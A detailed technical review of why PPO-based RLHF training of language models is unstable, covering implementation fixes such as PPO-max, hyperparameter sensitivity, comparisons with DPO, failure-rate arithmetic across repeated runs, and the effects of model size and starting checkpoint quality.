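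| Technique | Result | Included in PPO-max |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing rewards by a running standard deviation | No clear improvement | No |
| Normalising rewards and cutting off extreme values | More stable at first, with signs of the same collapse in longer training | Yes |
| Normalising advantages and cutting off extreme values | Similar effect, but harder to tune | No |
| KL penalty with a weight of 0.05 | Lasting stability | Yes |
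| Bonus for varied token choices (entropy bonus) | Lasting stability, but only with exact settings | No |
| Limiting the size of each weight update (gradient clipping) | Little difference | Yes |
| Training the critic before PPO begins | More stable | Yes |

The first result contradicts the robot experiments, in which scaling the rewards was one of the most important changes. Programmers therefore can't assume that a technique that helps PPO control a robot will also help it train a language model.

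The entropy bonus can be effective only within a narrow range of settings. It rewards the policy for spreading its choices over more tokens, up to a threshold. Changing that threshold by only 10% made training fail. Two teams could therefore test the bonus at slightly different thresholds and report opposite results on whether it stabilises PPO.

Zheng and colleagues also found that techniques could interfere with one another. Changing the advantages conflicted with clipping the critic's loss, although some other combinations worked. They advise against mixing several rescaling methods. Adding every recommended fix could therefore make training less stable.

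PPO-max, the recipe they chose, normalises each group of rewards using the average and spread of past rewards, clips extreme values and then applies the KL penalty. The critic starts from the reward model and trains alone before PPO begins. The recipe also clips the critic's loss, limits the size of each update, keeps only a small store of answers for reuse and, like InstructGPT, mixes in next-token training on pretraining text. They used it to train a model for 10,000 steps without a collapse.

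Human judges preferred the PPO-max models to the SFT models in both Chinese and English. On English prompts about harmful topics, the PPO-max model won 62% of comparisons and the SFT model won 5%. On ordinary English requests for help, the PPO-max model won 44% and the SFT model won 30%. GPT-4 also compared the models with ChatGPT on harmful prompts. The English model lost 45% of these comparisons before PPO-max and 24% after, and the Chinese model lost 37% before and 29% after.

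These results show that the recipe can produce a useful model, but not how much more reliable the recipe is than ordinary PPO. The final evaluations compare PPO-max with the SFT models and ChatGPT, not with other versions of PPO. Zheng and colleagues don't report repeated seeds, and they acknowledge putting stability ahead of final quality. Part of the stability came from keeping the policy close to where it started. With the KL penalty, they saw answers improve while the KL divergence stayed near zero.

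The plain PPO that collapsed also appears to have run without a KL penalty, since the experiments treat the penalty as an addition. The collapse is therefore good evidence that PPO without restraints can exploit a reward model, but weaker evidence about OpenAI's and Meta's PPO, which included the penalty.

### How well the fixes carry over

Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, tried the reward normalisation from PPO-max on models at the company SaluteDevices, but training "often diverged suddenly". They got much better results by normalising the advantages in each batch, which Zheng and colleagues had considered harder to tune and left out of PPO-max.

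Normalising the advantages caused a different problem late in training. While the policy is still improving, large differences between advantages carry useful information. Once the reward levels off, the remaining differences are small and mostly noise, but dividing by the standard deviation enlarges them to the usual size. If the standard deviation falls from 2 to 0.1, for example, normalisation goes from halving the advantages to multiplying them by ten. The updates stay as large as before, but their direction becomes increasingly random.

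Kutalev and Markoff blame this effect for the gradual deterioration of their models. They responded by lowering the learning rate or by stopping early when scores fell on tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. The mechanism is plausible, but they don't report switching the normalisation off late in training to see whether the deterioration stopped.

Their reward model is another possible cause. They had trained it on answers from other language models, and when people preferred the shorter of two answers from their own model, it was often no better than chance at picking that answer. The final 7-billion-parameter PPO model improved on some kinds of task and got worse on others, which they attribute to the reward model. They also say they tested only the reward normalisation from PPO-max, not the whole recipe, so their experience doesn't refute PPO-max, but it shows that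 a team can't rely on a single published fix.

Several public recipes now include most of the fixes. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* describes a simple implementation that trains stably, with a critic that starts from the reward model, a fixed KL weight and the large penalty for unfinished answers. *Tulu 3* (2024), an open recipe for training language models, also starts the critic from a reward model and gives unfinished answers a reward of −10. It normalises the advantages and ensures that repeated passes over a text give the same probabilities. But its PPO stage uses tasks whose answers a program can check, so it doesn't test these details with a learned model of human preferences.

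The recipes still differ in ways that could matter. *VinePPO* (2024) turns off dropout and normalises the advantages. It cuts off answers that are too long and applies the reward at the last remaining token, rather than giving them a fixed penalty. This works if a fixed rule can score the shortened text, but a learned reward model would have to score an answer without the kind of ending found in its training data.

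Kutalev and Markoff mention two popular libraries, TRL and TRLX, that normalise advantages in each batch, but Lambert notes that popular open-source RLHF tools vary widely in their implementation details. A team using a well-known library therefore can't assume that it includes every fix, and has to check how its version handles dropout, padding and unfinished answers, and how it initialises the critic.

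### How much the details explain

Implementation details probably explain much of the early academic complaints. Several of the errors can ruin a run at any learning rate, so a group could spend its whole budget on tuning without finding the cause. With these details implemented, Huang and colleagues got good results at their two larger model sizes with a single learning rate and no search.

Industry teams could also build on code that already worked, an advantage their papers don't mention. OpenAI didn't release the code for InstructGPT, so Dubois and colleagues had to take the critic's starting point from the paper's description, and Huang and colleagues had to infer the rule for unfinished answers from the behaviour of a finished model. An outside group could easily miss a detail that OpenAI's engineers no longer thought about.

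The evidence is weaker on how often each detail causes failures. Engstrom and colleagues switched details on and off and ran each version with several seeds, but only on simulated robots. The language-model papers mostly report one curve per setting or a short remark about what worked, so we can't tell whether dropout, for example, raises the failure rate from 5% to 10% or to 90%.

Good code doesn't prevent every failure either. Huang and colleagues' two failed 1-billion-parameter runs used the same carefully checked code as their successful ones. Nvidia and Baidu still reported unstable reinforcement learning in 2025 and 2026, long after these recipes were public, and changing the padding token or initializing the critic better would not fix the causes they named.

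## Tuning, batch size and the number of runs

Even with correct code, a team must choose a learning rate, a batch size, a KL weight and several other settings, and a bad choice can ruin a run as thoroughly as a bug. Most papers report only their final settings. The most detailed public account of the search for good settings is in an appendix to *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, a 2023 paper mainly about how RLHF makes models forget earlier skills.

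### A tuning log for a 3-billion-parameter model

The researchers trained OpenLLaMA-3B on Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, using the open-source library TRL. They expected problems, citing the same translation study as the RAFT paper. As a precaution, they first fine-tuned the model on the preferred answers for one epoch (one pass through the data) and added a KL penalty. Runs still collapsed, with the model suddenly refusing to answer or stopping mid-sentence.

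They then tuned the learning rate, the KL weight, the batch size and the number of passes over each batch. A learning rate of 10⁻⁶ gave the best compromise between reward and stability, and two passes worked best. Training was unstable with batches of either 128 or 2,048 answers, so they settled on 512.

The appendix doesn't explain the batch-size result. Small batches give noisy updates, but the trouble at 2,048 is surprising because more answers should reduce the noise. The reason may be the number of updates. The final settings used 32 answers per update and went through each batch twice, which makes 32 updates for a batch of 512. If the update size was the same for 2,048 answers, PPO made 128 updates before the policy generated new answers. By the last update, the policy may have been very different from the version that wrote the answers.

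The KL weight had a sharp threshold at 0.05. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.05 raised the final reward, as expected from a weaker penalty. Below 0.05, the model collapsed before it reached its highest reward and ended up worse than at 0.05. The researchers saw this pattern across more than 20 runs but don't say how many used a weight below 0.05 or how many collapsed, so readers can't calculate a failure rate from the log.

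The best weight was therefore at the edge of the range that failed. A group that tried only 0.1 and 0.2 would have found PPO dependable, with a somewhat lower reward, while one that copied InstructGPT's 0.02 would have seen its model collapse.

In saved records from several runs, the critic's loss rose sharply before or at the same time as each collapse. The researchers tried a higher learning rate for the critic, a lower one, and one that changed every ten batches, but none significantly changed stability or reward. They also considered combining several reward models into a more cautious reward, but didn't have enough memory to load them.

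A trick that Google had used in pretraining PaLM helped. When a run collapsed, the researchers went back to the checkpoint from three iterations earlier, reinitialized the critic, trained it alone for one iteration and then continued. This led to a much higher reward, although training still collapsed easily after another 10 to 20 iterations. Such a run is hard to classify because it ended in collapse but produced a better-scoring checkpoint first.

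Even with the final settings, the reward varied enough that they trained with three seeds and kept the best model.

DPO needed much less work. The researchers tried three learning rates and KL weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, trained for up to three epochs and chose the version with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons. Computing this loss doesn't require generating answers. The loss was an imperfect guide, since the reward was slightly higher halfway through the first epoch than at the end, where the loss was lowest. The appendix mentions no collapsed DPO runs.

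### Settings that don't carry over

Other projects got good results in the range where the 3-billion-parameter model failed. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the same Anthropic data with four KL weights. The finished models' average scores from a separate reward model, not used in training, were 0.705 with no penalty, 0.720 at a weight of 0.05, 0.718 at 0.1 and 0.629 at 0.2. Removing the penalty barely lowered the score, and the highest weight lowered it the most.

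Such differences arise partly because the effect of a KL weight depends on the reward model. If one reward model typically separates good answers from bad ones by 1 point and another by 10, a weight of 0.05 restrains the policy a tenth as much with the second. For example, *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025), which used reward models trained for one, two and three epochs, reports that PPO was highly sensitive to the reward model. When the reward model was overfitted or overconfident, the KL penalty stopped working and the policy repeated high-reward tokens.

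The length of training that works also differs between setups. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* reports collapse when training went beyond one epoch, while Xu and colleagues trained for five epochs on dialogue and 16 on programming. Batches of 64 answers worked well in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, though the smallest unstable batch in the 3-billion-parameter runs was twice that size.

Some recent academic comparisons use far smaller batches. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) ran PPO with eight answers per update, processed in four groups of two. The table lists settings from four projects.

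| Project | Learning rate | Answers per batch | KL weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 512 | 0.05 or higher |
| Xu and colleagues | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 512 | 0.1 |
| *Tulu 3*, with a learned reward | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 224 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 | 0.05 |

The highest learning rate in these papers is 33 times the lowest. Xu and colleagues used the highest rate on models with up to 34 billion parameters, even though it is above the threshold at which every InstructGPT run without pretraining text diverged. A newcomer who takes the learning rate from one paper and the batch size from another is using a combination that nobody has tested.

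### What better settings did for PPO

Xu and colleagues, most of them at Tsinghua University, wanted to know why ChatGPT and Claude used PPO while DPO led academic benchmarks. They suspected that the academic versions of PPO were poorly configured. They tested PPO on two dialogue datasets (Anthropic's data and SafeRLHF, which labels answers for safety as well as helpfulness) and two sets of competitive programming problems, APPS and CodeContest. In the programming tasks, a program that passed every test received a reward of 10 and any other program received 0, so these tasks test PPO without a learned model of human preferences.

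The experiments started with a basic PPO that used batches of 64 answers and added three changes in turn: advantage normalisation, a larger batch, and a reference model that slowly follows the policy, updated with a moving average of the policy's weights. This last change loosens the KL penalty, which still keeps the policy close to its own recent past but no longer limits how far it can move from the SFT model over a whole run.

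| Version | Dialogue: average reward | APPS, easiest problems: solved within 5 attempts | CodeContest: solved within 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 0.532 | 38.6% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 7.7% |
| With normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1% | 15.4% |
| With larger batches as well | 0.716 | 42.3% | 19.6% |
| With a slowly updated reference model as well | 0.718 | 44.4% | 21.4% |

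The dialogue model had 7 billion parameters and the programming models had 34 billion. On dialogue, basic PPO achieved 94% of the final gain, so a group that tested only dialogue would have had no reason to report a problem. But on APPS, basic PPO solved fewer than half as many of the easiest problems as the SFT model it started from.

In Xu and colleagues' results, normalising the advantages produced the biggest jump on both programming tasks, although they credit larger batches with the greatest benefit. On APPS, normalisation only brought the model back to about the SFT level, and the larger batch took it past that. The researchers added the changes in a fixed order and report one result per version, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of a larger batch alone or how much the results vary between seeds.

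Rare rewards are one likely reason batch size mattered more for programming. Suppose 1% of a model's programs pass all the tests. A batch of 64 programs then has a 53% chance (0.99⁶⁴) of containing no correct program for PPO to learn from. With 512 programs, the chance falls to 0.6%. A reward model for dialogue gives every answer a graded score, so even a small batch contains some information about which answers are better.

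### PPO's lead over DPO

Xu and colleagues' final PPO beat ordinary DPO on both dialogue datasets and on CodeContest. On APPS they tested only an iterative form of DPO, which PPO also beat. On Anthropic's data, GPT-4 rated PPO's answer better on 42 of 100 prompts and DPO's better on 30, with 28 ties. If GPT-4 were equally likely to pick either method's answer, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in five. Human judges also favoured PPO, by 45% to 29%.

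The two models differed more on SafeRLHF, where 99.5% of the PPO model's answers were safe, compared with 95.8% for DPO. PPO also scored higher for helpfulness (1.69 against −2.86). But that DPO model was one of several that Xu and colleagues trained on differently filtered data. Another scored 2.46 for helpfulness, higher than PPO, but only 80.8% of its answers were safe. None of their DPO models matched PPO on both measures.

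The gap was widest on programming. When the 34-billion-parameter models could write 1,000 programs for each CodeContest problem and submit ten, the PPO model solved 22.4% of the problems, the SFT model 15.2% and the DPO model none. The DPO model had collapsed and wrote many meaningless code fragments. PPO didn't always improve on the SFT model it started from. On the easiest APPS problems, the 7-billion-parameter PPO model solved 29.4% and its SFT model 30.0%.

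The paper's theoretical explanation is that DPO can favour answers that are missing from its training data. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the reference model gives the first two a probability of 0.5 each and the third a probability of 0. The data contain a single comparison, in which the first answer beats the second. With a as the policy's probability for the first answer and b for the second, the DPO loss is

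L = log(1 + (b/a)^β)

The loss reaches its minimum whenever b = 0 and a is above 0. A policy that gives the first answer a probability of 0.1 and the third 0.9 therefore minimizes the loss, although nobody judged the third answer. PPO can't arrive at this policy because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference model never writes. Real language models give every answer at least a tiny probability, so PPO's protection is weaker in practice. But PPO trains on the policy's own samples, so the penalty can still act on answers outside the data.

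If missing answers are the problem, fresh data should help. In iterative DPO, the current policy writes new answers, a reward model picks the better ones, DPO trains on the resulting pairs, and the cycle repeats. On Anthropic's data, this raised DPO's score from 0.611 to 0.678, closing 63% of the gap with PPO, which scored 0.718. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) cites several earlier studies in which iterative DPO gave much stronger results than DPO on a fixed dataset. Much of PPO's advantage in dialogue may therefore come from training on the policy's current answers rather than from how PPO updates the policy. On programming, iterative DPO still did worse than the SFT model at every size tested.

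Xu and colleagues also tuned PPO more thoroughly than DPO. For DPO, they tried several batch sizes and three KL weights, but their appendix lists only one learning rate, 10⁻⁶, twice the rate that Interconnects reported for successful DPO models. DPO's score of zero on CodeContest looks more like a failed run than the best DPO can do.

### Smaller gaps in other comparisons

*Unpacking DPO and PPO*, which searched over settings for both methods, found a much smaller difference. PPO was ahead by an average of 0.7 points, which was statistically significant. Lambert, one of its authors, wrote in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* that the project was meant to test whether PPO could work as well as people in industry said it did. He had heard in private conversations that it beat DPO by well over 5% on average.

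On the best dataset in the project, UltraFeedback, switching from DPO to PPO raised a 13-billion-parameter model's average score by 1.2 points. With DPO, replacing Anthropic's older comparisons with UltraFeedback had made a bigger difference. A 70-billion-parameter reward model and more reasoning prompts, two other ideas Lambert had often heard, brought no reliable improvement. Lambert points out that the people making the private claims didn't say which tests they meant. The 1.2-point gain therefore doesn't disprove those claims, but no published comparison on general tests supports them either.

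In *Tulu 3*, PPO finished slightly behind DPO. The team used the same prompts for both methods and tried several KL weights for PPO, but trained the reward model only once, without tuning it. They thought it entirely possible that more tuning would have improved PPO's score. *D2PO* (2024) reports that standard DPO beat PPO in two of four settings, and that DPO generally beat PPO when its loss was applied to freshly generated answers. This again suggests that fresh answers matter more than the choice of loss.

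Gaps of around one point are hard to distinguish from chance. *QLPO* (2026) used GRPO and a variant of it to train two models on reasoning tasks, with three seeds each. Average accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.4 to 0.7 points across seeds. If PPO and DPO scores each have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the difference between one run of each has a standard deviation of about 0.7, so a single comparison could show PPO 0.7 points ahead even when the methods are equally good. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* averaged over several datasets, which makes its result more convincing than one pair of runs.

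PPO may also vary more between seeds than DPO does. *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with three seeds per method and measured how similar the direction of the weight changes was across seeds (1 means identical). For models trained to be more helpful, the average similarity was 0.998 with DPO and 0.925 with PPO. The paper suggests that reward noise causes the difference. PPO runs also train on different text, because each policy generates its own answers, while every DPO run uses the same preference pairs. Models with different weights can be equally good, so this is only indirect evidence about quality.

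*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), which trained models to describe the internal states of language models in words, provides direct evidence on DPO's repeatability. DPO improved one score by an average of 0.089 over five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.010. The task is very different from ordinary RLHF, and the test had no PPO runs for comparison.

### How one failure rate can support both reputations

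Suppose every run fails with probability p, whatever happens in the other runs. All n runs fail with probability pⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

P(at least one success) = 1 − pⁿ

If each run independently has a 40% chance of failing (p = 0.4), the chance that at least one succeeds is 60% with one run, 93.6% with three and 99.99% with ten. Repeated attempts therefore quickly make a high failure rate hard to see.

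| Failure rate per run | 1 run | 3 runs | 10 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 99.9% | Over 99.99% |
| 40% | 60% | 93.6% | 99.99% |
| 70% | 30% | 65.7% | 97.2% |
| 90% | 10% | 27.1% | 65.1% |

Suppose ten companies can each afford ten runs and ten university groups can each afford one, all using the same method with a 40% failure rate per run. All ten companies will almost certainly get at least one good model, while about four of the university groups will get none. If the companies publish their models and the unsuccessful groups report that PPO is unstable, both accounts will be accurate even though they describe the same method.

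Picking the best run raises the reported score even when no run fails. If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten is 1.54 above. With a standard deviation of 0.7 points between seeds, reporting the best of three adds about 0.6 points, nearly as much as PPO's average lead over DPO in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*. A comparison between the best of three PPO seeds and a single DPO run could produce such a lead through selection alone.

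### When extra runs don't help

Runs that share a fault fail together. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a team's code contains a bug that ruins every run, and that each run fails 25% of the time if the code is sound. The first run still has a 40% chance of failing, but the chance of at least one success is now

P(at least one success) = (1 − 0.2)(1 − 0.25ⁿ)

This gives 60% for one run, 79% for three and 80% for ten. Runs after the first few add almost nothing, so the team would do better to spend its time checking the code.

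In *Ontology Concept Overlap as a Training Signal*, Tanna and Jindal (2026) trained small models to answer medical questions. They tried four PPO configurations that differed in learning rate, KL weight and maximum answer length. All four runs failed, and in each the loss had passed 28.9 by step 31. If each run had an independent 40% chance of failing, all four would fail only 2.6% of the time, so a common cause is more likely. All four used a single GPU with a batch size of 1, and Tanna and Jindal limit their conclusion to that set-up. They blame the critic, which had to learn a prediction for every token from one score per answer.

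Part of their reward came from a language model that judged the answers. According to the formula in the paper, this part depended only on the judge's certainty about its rating, so a confident 0 out of 5 earned as much as a confident 5. Running more seeds can't correct that fault. The fault doesn't explain the divergence by itself, because GRPO successfully trained models with 3 and 3.8 billion parameters using a reward that included the same judge. But GRPO collapsed in every configuration at 7 billion parameters, so replacing PPO didn't remove the risk.

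The selection formula also holds only if the team can recognise the good run. In Huang and colleagues' summarisation experiments, the two failed runs had higher rewards than the good ones. If failed runs always had higher rewards, a team that kept the highest-reward run would get a good model only if all n runs succeeded, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.4, that probability falls from 60% for one run to 22% for three and 0.6% for ten.

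A large budget for tuning runs helps only if there is a trustworthy way to evaluate the results. OpenAI had human judges rate its candidate models, which guards against choosing a poor model because its reward is high. A small group that can't pay for judges and relies on the reward curve has fewer runs and a worse way of choosing among them.

### Equal budgets

A comparison between PPO and DPO can favour the method that gets more tuning attempts. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* searched over three KL weights for PPO but used a library's default settings for DPO. This gave PPO the advantage, although the paper's purpose was to promote a third method.

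An early experiment in *Tulu 3* shows how much the number of attempts matters. It started from an SFT model with an average score of 55.7 and compared two settings for PPO with six for a version of DPO that corrects for answer length. The PPO models scored 54.5 and 55.5, and the DPO models scored 46.8, 53.4, 55.2, 55.7, 56.1 and 57.3. The best DPO model beat the best PPO model by 1.8 points, but PPO scored higher when averaged across settings, at 55.0 against 54.1.

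If the team had tried only two of those six DPO settings, picked at random, the better one would have scored 56.1 on average, and DPO's lead would have shrunk from 1.8 points to 0.6. DPO's scores also varied more across settings, with 10.5 points between the best and worst, but two PPO runs with different KL weights are too few to show how sensitive PPO was.

Giving both methods identical settings is also unfair. *MARGE* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning, reports that PPO failed to converge with the sampling settings used for the paper's own method, so the PPO baseline needed a separate search for settings. Using the same settings for both would have led the paper to report a PPO failure that a different temperature or sampling rule could prevent.

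*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) used a better procedure, choosing settings and checkpoints for both DPO and PPO by their win rate against the SFT model on held-out prompts, without looking at the final test scores. This applies the same standard to both methods and avoids picking a model that was just lucky on the test. A fair comparison would also retrain the chosen settings with new seeds, since the seed that scored best in the search was probably a lucky one.

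Equal tuning effort for PPO and DPO can mean the same number of runs or the same amount of computing, and the difference is large. In *Tulu 3*, PPO took about 28 hours on two machines and DPO about 4 hours on one, so one PPO run used as much computing as 14 DPO runs. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, PPO took about three days and DPO about nine hours. Matching the number of runs therefore gives PPO far more computing, while matching the computing gives DPO a much wider search. Neither choice is wrong, but readers can't interpret the result unless the paper states which one it made.

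The budget should also include staff time. According to Interconnects, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* required a few weeks of graduate students' work to get its PPO code running.

Failed runs further increase the compute needed to get a usable model. If a run takes C machine-hours and fails with probability p, a team that repeats it until one succeeds will use C/(1 − p) machine-hours on average. A PPO run in *Tulu 3* uses 56 machine-hours, so with a 40% failure rate each usable model would take about 93. A DPO run uses 4 machine-hours, so DPO would have to fail 93% of the time before a usable model took as much compute as one from PPO, even if PPO never failed. Developers with large compute budgets may accept this difference for one extra point of quality. A group with 100 machine-hours could do 25 DPO runs but only one PPO run, with no room for a hyperparameter search.

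## Model size and the quality of the starting model

A group that can afford only one PPO run usually can't afford a large model either. If small models are harder to train, university groups will see more failures than companies even with the same code and number of attempts. Anthropic found its smaller models harder to stabilise, and Huang and colleagues had two summarisation runs fail, both at 1 billion parameters, the smallest size they tried.

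Companies and universities have trained models of similar sizes. OpenAI's smallest InstructGPT model had 1.3 billion parameters and worked well, while many of the academic comparisons that favoured other methods over PPO used models with 6 or 7 billion. Other things also usually change with size. A smaller model usually writes worse before RLHF begins, and a group with little memory may train only a small set of added weights or use less precise arithmetic. Failures that look like an effect of size could come from any of these differences.

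### Why a strong start should help

Classic reinforcement learning often starts with a policy that acts at random, while RLHF starts with a model that already writes fluent answers. Ahmadian and colleagues, at the AI company Cohere, argue that this removes much of the danger PPO was built to guard against. Their Llama model has 32,000 possible actions at every step, one for each token in its vocabulary, but only a few of them have any real chance of being chosen. After the first token of an answer, the most likely token typically had about 60% of the probability, and the top 16 together had more than 90%.

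The policy gradient shows why this makes updates less erratic. When the policy samples a token with probability p and advantage A, the update changes that token's raw score by an amount proportional to

A(1 − p)

If all 32,000 tokens are equally likely, 1 − p is almost 1, so every sampled token gets a nearly full-sized push in the direction set by its noisy advantage. A token with a probability of 0.95 gets only 5% of the full push. The protection is incomplete, because a token with a probability of 0.01 still gets 99% of the full push when the policy samples it.

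As evidence, Ahmadian and colleagues report that PPO clipped less than 5% of the time and that turning clipping off did no harm. They made two updates per batch, and clipping can affect only the second. If their average covers both updates, the clipping rate in the second could be as high as 10%, which is still low.

They also used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, which keeps the ratios near 1 whether or not the starting model is good. Their measurements therefore show that the updates were small, but not that the strong starting model was the reason. Running the same settings from a much weaker model would have tested whether it was.

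### PPO against simpler methods

Many of PPO's components may be unnecessary if the updates are already stable. Ahmadian and colleagues compared PPO with three simpler methods: vanilla policy gradient, REINFORCE and RLOO. Vanilla policy gradient keeps the critic but drops the ratio and the clipping. REINFORCE treats the whole answer as one action and subtracts the average of past rewards from that answer's reward. They used GPT-4 to compare each model's answers to 1,000 test prompts with reference answers from the dataset.

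| Method | Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Pythia 6.9B | Dialogue, Llama 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| RLOO, four answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |

According to the paper's introduction, vanilla policy gradient beats PPO by 3.2% to 20.3%. These figures are percentage points of win rate. The leads in the table are 2.8, 7.2 and 20.3 points, so the 3.2 seems to be an error. The 2.8-point lead could also be due to chance, because with 1,000 prompts the difference between two such win rates has a standard error of about 2 points if the judgments are independent.

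The largest lead is over the PPO model whose answers averaged 16.5 tokens. GPT-4 judged which answer was more helpful, which put such short answers at a disadvantage. Ahmadian and colleagues tried two learning rates for PPO and kept the KL weight at 0.10, so a wider search might have produced a better baseline.

Their results also give only limited support to the idea that a strong starting model makes PPO work. On the dialogue data, replacing Pythia with Llama raised vanilla policy gradient's win rate by 15.9 points but PPO's by only 2.8. The Llama runs used batches of 2,048 answers instead of 512, so the pretrained model wasn't the only difference. Both models have about 7 billion parameters, so the paper doesn't test the effect of size.

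Ahmadian and colleagues describe online reinforcement learning as "unstable and sensitive" and say that PPO needs niche expertise to tune, yet they find the RLHF setting fairly stable. They cite Engstrom and colleagues' work on simulated robots for the first claim and rely on their own language-model runs for the second. They don't mention any PPO run that diverged. Both claims can be true, since an algorithm can take small, steady steps towards a mediocre result and still need an expert to improve it.

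### PPO below 500 million parameters

If a strong starting model helps keep PPO stable, PPO should be less stable on models that write badly. Haque, Islam and Karray (2026), in *Towards Robust Reinforcement Learning for Small-Scale Language Model Agents*, ran PPO on five models with 70 million to 410 million parameters, three from the Pythia family and two from SmolLM2. They trained each model separately on children's stories, news articles and Wikipedia text, for a total of 15 configurations. They identified three ways PPO can fail.

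The first is a software fault. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the memory-saving method from the RAFT experiments, which adds a set of weights called an adapter. In some versions of the software, loading the SFT model's adapter into PPO marks these weights as untrainable. The run still computes rewards and losses, but the model never changes. They fixed this by merging the adapter into the main weights and attaching a new one. The fault doesn't depend on model size, so a 70-billion-parameter model loaded the same way would also stay frozen.

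The second failure involves bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that saves memory by storing fewer digits. PPO computes its ratio from the difference between two log probabilities, and when these are nearly equal, the rounding error can be larger than the difference. Haque and colleagues saw ratios above one million in the first updates of models with fewer than 200 million parameters, and they switched PPO to 32-bit arithmetic.

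Rounding the final log probabilities can't easily explain ratios that large. Near a log probability of −10, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.0625 apart, so an error of one step changes the ratio by about 6%. A ratio of one million requires the log probabilities to differ by 13.8. Larger errors must have entered earlier in the computation, or something else was wrong as well.

In the third failure, extreme rewards push the policy into text that is very unlikely under the reference model, and the output becomes incoherent. Haque and colleagues normalised the rewards and limited them to three standard deviations. They also skipped any minibatch whose average ratio exceeded 5 and restored the previous weights if any weight became undefined.

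With these safeguards, all 15 runs finished, but only three had a statistically significant gain in reward, all in the two largest models. One of those models, Pythia-410M, got significantly worse on Wikipedia text. The researchers conclude that PPO needs an informative reward and an SFT model with a perplexity below 20, and that these matter more than the number of parameters.

The perplexity rule fits the results only loosely. Of the eight configurations with perplexity below 20, five improved and three did not. Of the seven above 20, five got worse and two barely changed. The three that did not improve below 20 were all on news articles, where no model improved at any perplexity. An uninformative reward might explain this, in which case a team can't rely on the perplexity rule alone.

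The results don't separate the effect of fluency from that of size. On children's stories, SmolLM2-135M and Pythia-410M started with similar perplexities (7.0 and 6.5), but PPO's estimated win rate against the SFT model was 53.0% for the smaller model and 59.9% for the larger. This suggests that starting perplexity isn't the only thing that matters, although the two families split text into tokens differently, so their perplexities aren't strictly comparable.

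These win rates are also based on scores from the same reward model used to train PPO, so an over-optimised model would count as a success. Haque and colleagues report no repeated seeds. They tested the safeguards only on Pythia-70M. The version that failed in its first minibatch used 16-bit arithmetic but also lacked a reference model, so the test doesn't show whether the arithmetic caused the failure. They also didn't train a larger model with the same code, so there is no evidence that any of the three failures is specific to small models.

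### Changing the starting model at a fixed size

Researchers can separate starting quality from size by saving checkpoints during pretraining and beginning reinforcement learning from each. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (Bansal, Mohri and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 1-billion-parameter model, using GRPO on school mathematics problems whose answers a program could check.

Accuracy rose from about 2% to 18% with one seed but did not improve with others when runs started from a checkpoint trained on 4 billion tokens. This dependence on the seed had disappeared by the 10-billion-token checkpoint. Both checkpoints had the same number of parameters, so the weaker starting model probably caused the dependence.

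These failures were not visible in the training reward. In the two runs that Bansal and colleagues plot, the training curves were nearly identical, but the failed run's reward on held-out problems rose only to about 10%, all of it for correct formatting. The main results for these early checkpoints include only the successful runs. Bansal and colleagues don't report what share of seeds failed, so the experiment shows an effect on reliability but doesn't measure its size.

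A 4-billion-parameter model was better at competition mathematics before reinforcement learning than a 1-billion-parameter model pretrained on the same text, but it gained no more from reinforcement learning than the smaller model did. Giving the smaller model 10 billion extra tokens of mostly mathematical text produced substantially larger gains.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) varied both factors more systematically in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*. They trained models of four sizes, from 20 million to 680 million parameters, to play chess, and applied GRPO after different amounts of pretraining, for 36 combinations in all. The loss at the end of pretraining predicted performance after reinforcement learning, with a rank correlation of up to 0.99 in absolute value. Models pretrained on more data also improved faster. With the same amount of data, larger models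 improved only slightly faster than smaller ones. The study measured performance but didn't count failed runs.

Training a large model can also be unstable if the starting checkpoint is poor. *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on a 30-billion-parameter model, starting from checkpoints taken after 1, 8 and 16 passes over the supervised fine-tuning data. Training eventually collapsed from the 1-pass and 16-pass checkpoints. After one pass, the model called tools often but hadn't learned to use them well, and reinforcement learning amplified its mistakes. After 16 passes, its training–inference mismatch was about five times that of the 8-pass checkpoint, and it was more likely to produce extremely improbable tokens.

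Too much fine-tuning can be as harmful as too little, so the argument from concentrated probabilities holds only up to a point. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) cites work linking poor GRPO results to over-trained checkpoints whose answers have become too similar. If a model writes the same answer four times, all four get the same reward, so every advantage is zero. The cited researchers suggest measuring how varied a model's outputs are before reinforcement learning begins.

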